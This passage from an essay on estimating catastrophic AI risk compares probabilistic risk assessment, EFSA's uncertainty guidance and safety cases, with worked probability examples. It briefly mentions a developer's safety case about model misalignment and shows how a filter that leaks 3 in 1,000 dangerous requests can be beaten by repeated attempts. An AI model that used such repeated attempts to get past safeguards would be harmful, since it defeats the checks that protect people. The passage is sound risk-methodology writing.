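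The overall rating also doesn't depend on how many dangers there are. Suppose a system has ten ways of causing 1,000 deaths, each with a 2% chance. Each gets a 6, so the card shows a 6. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 18%, which would get a 7. A careful reader could notice this from the log of the assessors' reasons and a second table, which counts the scenarios in each combination of bands.

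Assessors must still rely on judgement for much of the method, including deciding which dangers to pursue, when to stop looking and which band to choose. *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk*, a page on the project's website, lists as weaknesses the subjective probabilities, the time and expertise required, and the chance that ready-made categories may narrow assessors' thinking. It also rates current methods of assessing AI and finds probabilistic risk assessment the most balanced, but the project developed that method and so is not best placed to compare it with its rivals.

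Wisakanto and colleagues report that specialists in high-risk industries reviewed the method and liked how it breaks scenarios into steps. The paper describes the workbook for applying it as an early version that had only begun user testing. A better test would be to give several teams the same AI system and see whether they identify the same dangers and choose similar bands. Wide disagreement would show that the report card depends mainly on who fills it in, though agreement wouldn't prove that the estimates were right.

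### Quantify what you can and describe the rest

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on food, animal and plant risks, requires assessors to combine numbers and words. Its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) tells them to identify their uncertainties and express the combined effect of as many as possible as a probability. They must describe any they can't include, explain why, and state what they have assumed instead. EFSA's *Guidance on quantitative pest risk assessment* applies the same rule to plant pests.

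Under this rule, an assessor may not call an unquantified uncertainty "minor" or "unlikely", because anyone who can say that has already roughly judged its size. The assessor should include the uncertainty in the probability instead. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that can't give even a wide range for the risk of catastrophe has no basis for calling that risk "low".

To give a probability, assessors need a clearly defined question that a study could settle, at least in principle. Benford and colleagues advise them to check the question word by word and replace terms such as "high" or "safe". Assessors can then treat a verbal conclusion as the answer to a yes-or-no question and say how likely it is to be true.

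This would have been useful in the hormones dispute, where the EU's scientific committee said the data did not allow a quantitative estimate of the risk. The committee might still have been able to say, for example, that there was a 10–33% probability that the residues gave cancer to more than one consumer in a million. Here, one in a million is a rate of illness, and 10–33% is how sure the scientists are that the true rate is higher.

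EFSA also has a scale that pairs words with probability ranges, from "almost impossible" (0–1%) to "almost certain" (99–100%). Its experts may give a different range if it fits their judgement better. They choose the range first, and if they add the word, they must print the range beside it. The lowest band would be too wide for most catastrophic risks, since a 1-in-200 chance of killing a million people counts as "almost impossible". Someone assessing AI risks would need to choose a narrower range, as EFSA allows.

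The guidance includes a simple way to combine rough judgements. Suppose there is less than a 10% chance that a food contains more than 10 milligrams of a substance per kilogram, and less than a 5% chance that people eat more than 0.2 kilograms of the food a day. Then there is less than a 15% chance that they take in more than 10 × 0.2 = 2 milligrams a day. Intake can exceed 2 milligrams only if at least one of the two quantities exceeds its limit, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the two chances.

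This method works whether or not the two uncertainties are related, so it avoids the assumption of independence that weakens many AI risk models. For instance, an assessor might judge that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 20 groups will attempt a certain attack in a year, and less than a 5% chance that their average probability of success is above 1 in 1,000. There is then less than a 15% chance that the expected number of successful attacks exceeds 0.02 a year. However, the probabilities add up quickly. With ten inputs, each with a 10% chance of exceeding its limit, the upper bound on the final chance is 100%, which is uninformative.

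EFSA has tested its approach more widely than anyone has tested the two methods for AI. EFSA says that each of its panels and units applied a draft of the guidance to at least one assessment during a one-year trial. In one of these, *Animal welfare aspects in respect of the slaughter or killing* of pregnant livestock, the assessors used expert elicitation to quantify their uncertainty about two of their assigned questions and answered the others from the scientific literature. The trial shows that scientists in many fields can follow the guidance, but establishing whether their probabilities are accurate would require comparing them with later findings.

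EFSA's approach also depends on assessors knowing what they are unsure about. A probability is only as reliable as the assumptions about whatever remains unquantified, and it leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of. Benford and colleagues say that decision-makers should understand this as a limit of all science, so assessors don't have to repeat it in every report. That is reasonable for a plant disease that biologists have studied for a century, but unknown dangers may be a large part of the risk from a new AI model, and a report that doesn't mention this limit could mislead.

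### Arguments with numbers in them

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer begins with a main claim, such as "this model will not enable a novice to make a biological weapon", and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. Anthropic's argument about misalignment, with its eight main claims, has a similar structure.

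Only some of the claims need numbers. A developer might argue in words that the model lacks a skill essential for making a weapon, and cite a laboratory trial. For its safeguards, it might report that a filter let through 3 of 1,000 dangerous requests. It would still need to argue what such numbers imply about the risk. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who could try 500 times would have about a 78% chance of getting at least one request through. The developer would therefore have to show that it closes suspicious accounts long before the 500th attempt.

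Wisakanto and colleagues propose using safety cases and probabilistic risk assessment together. A risk estimate can support or cast doubt on a claim in the safety case, and evidence from the safety case can justify a low probability for one step in a path to harm. For example, if tests show convincingly that a model lacks a skill, assessors can assign a very low probability to every path that requires it. They would have to revise those estimates when a more capable model came out.

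One false claim can make the whole argument fail, and readers may not see how much doubt has built up if the case is written entirely in words. Suppose a conclusion depends on five claims, and a developer is 90% sure of each. If the claims are independent, the developer should be only 59% sure that all five are true. If it doesn't know how they are related, EFSA's method of adding up the doubts gives a minimum of 50%. The figure could be as high as 90% if the claims tend to be true or false together. None of these figures would justify releasing a model that might cause a catastrophe, although each claim looks fairly secure alone.

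Wisakanto and colleagues also worry that developers will choose a convenient scope. For instance, a developer that makes its case only for use through its own website doesn't have to consider what happens if someone steals the model. Choosing the scope, structuring the argument and deciding how much evidence each claim needs all require judgement.

Safety cases have a mixed record in other industries. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. He recommended calling such documents "risk cases" to encourage the people writing them to look for problems instead of reassurance.

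A new name will not do much if the same people write and check the argument. AI developers could instead give their safety cases to an outside team of scenario writers, who would describe a disaster in which the main claim turns out to be false. The developer would then have to identify the claim that failed in the scenario and say how likely that failure is.
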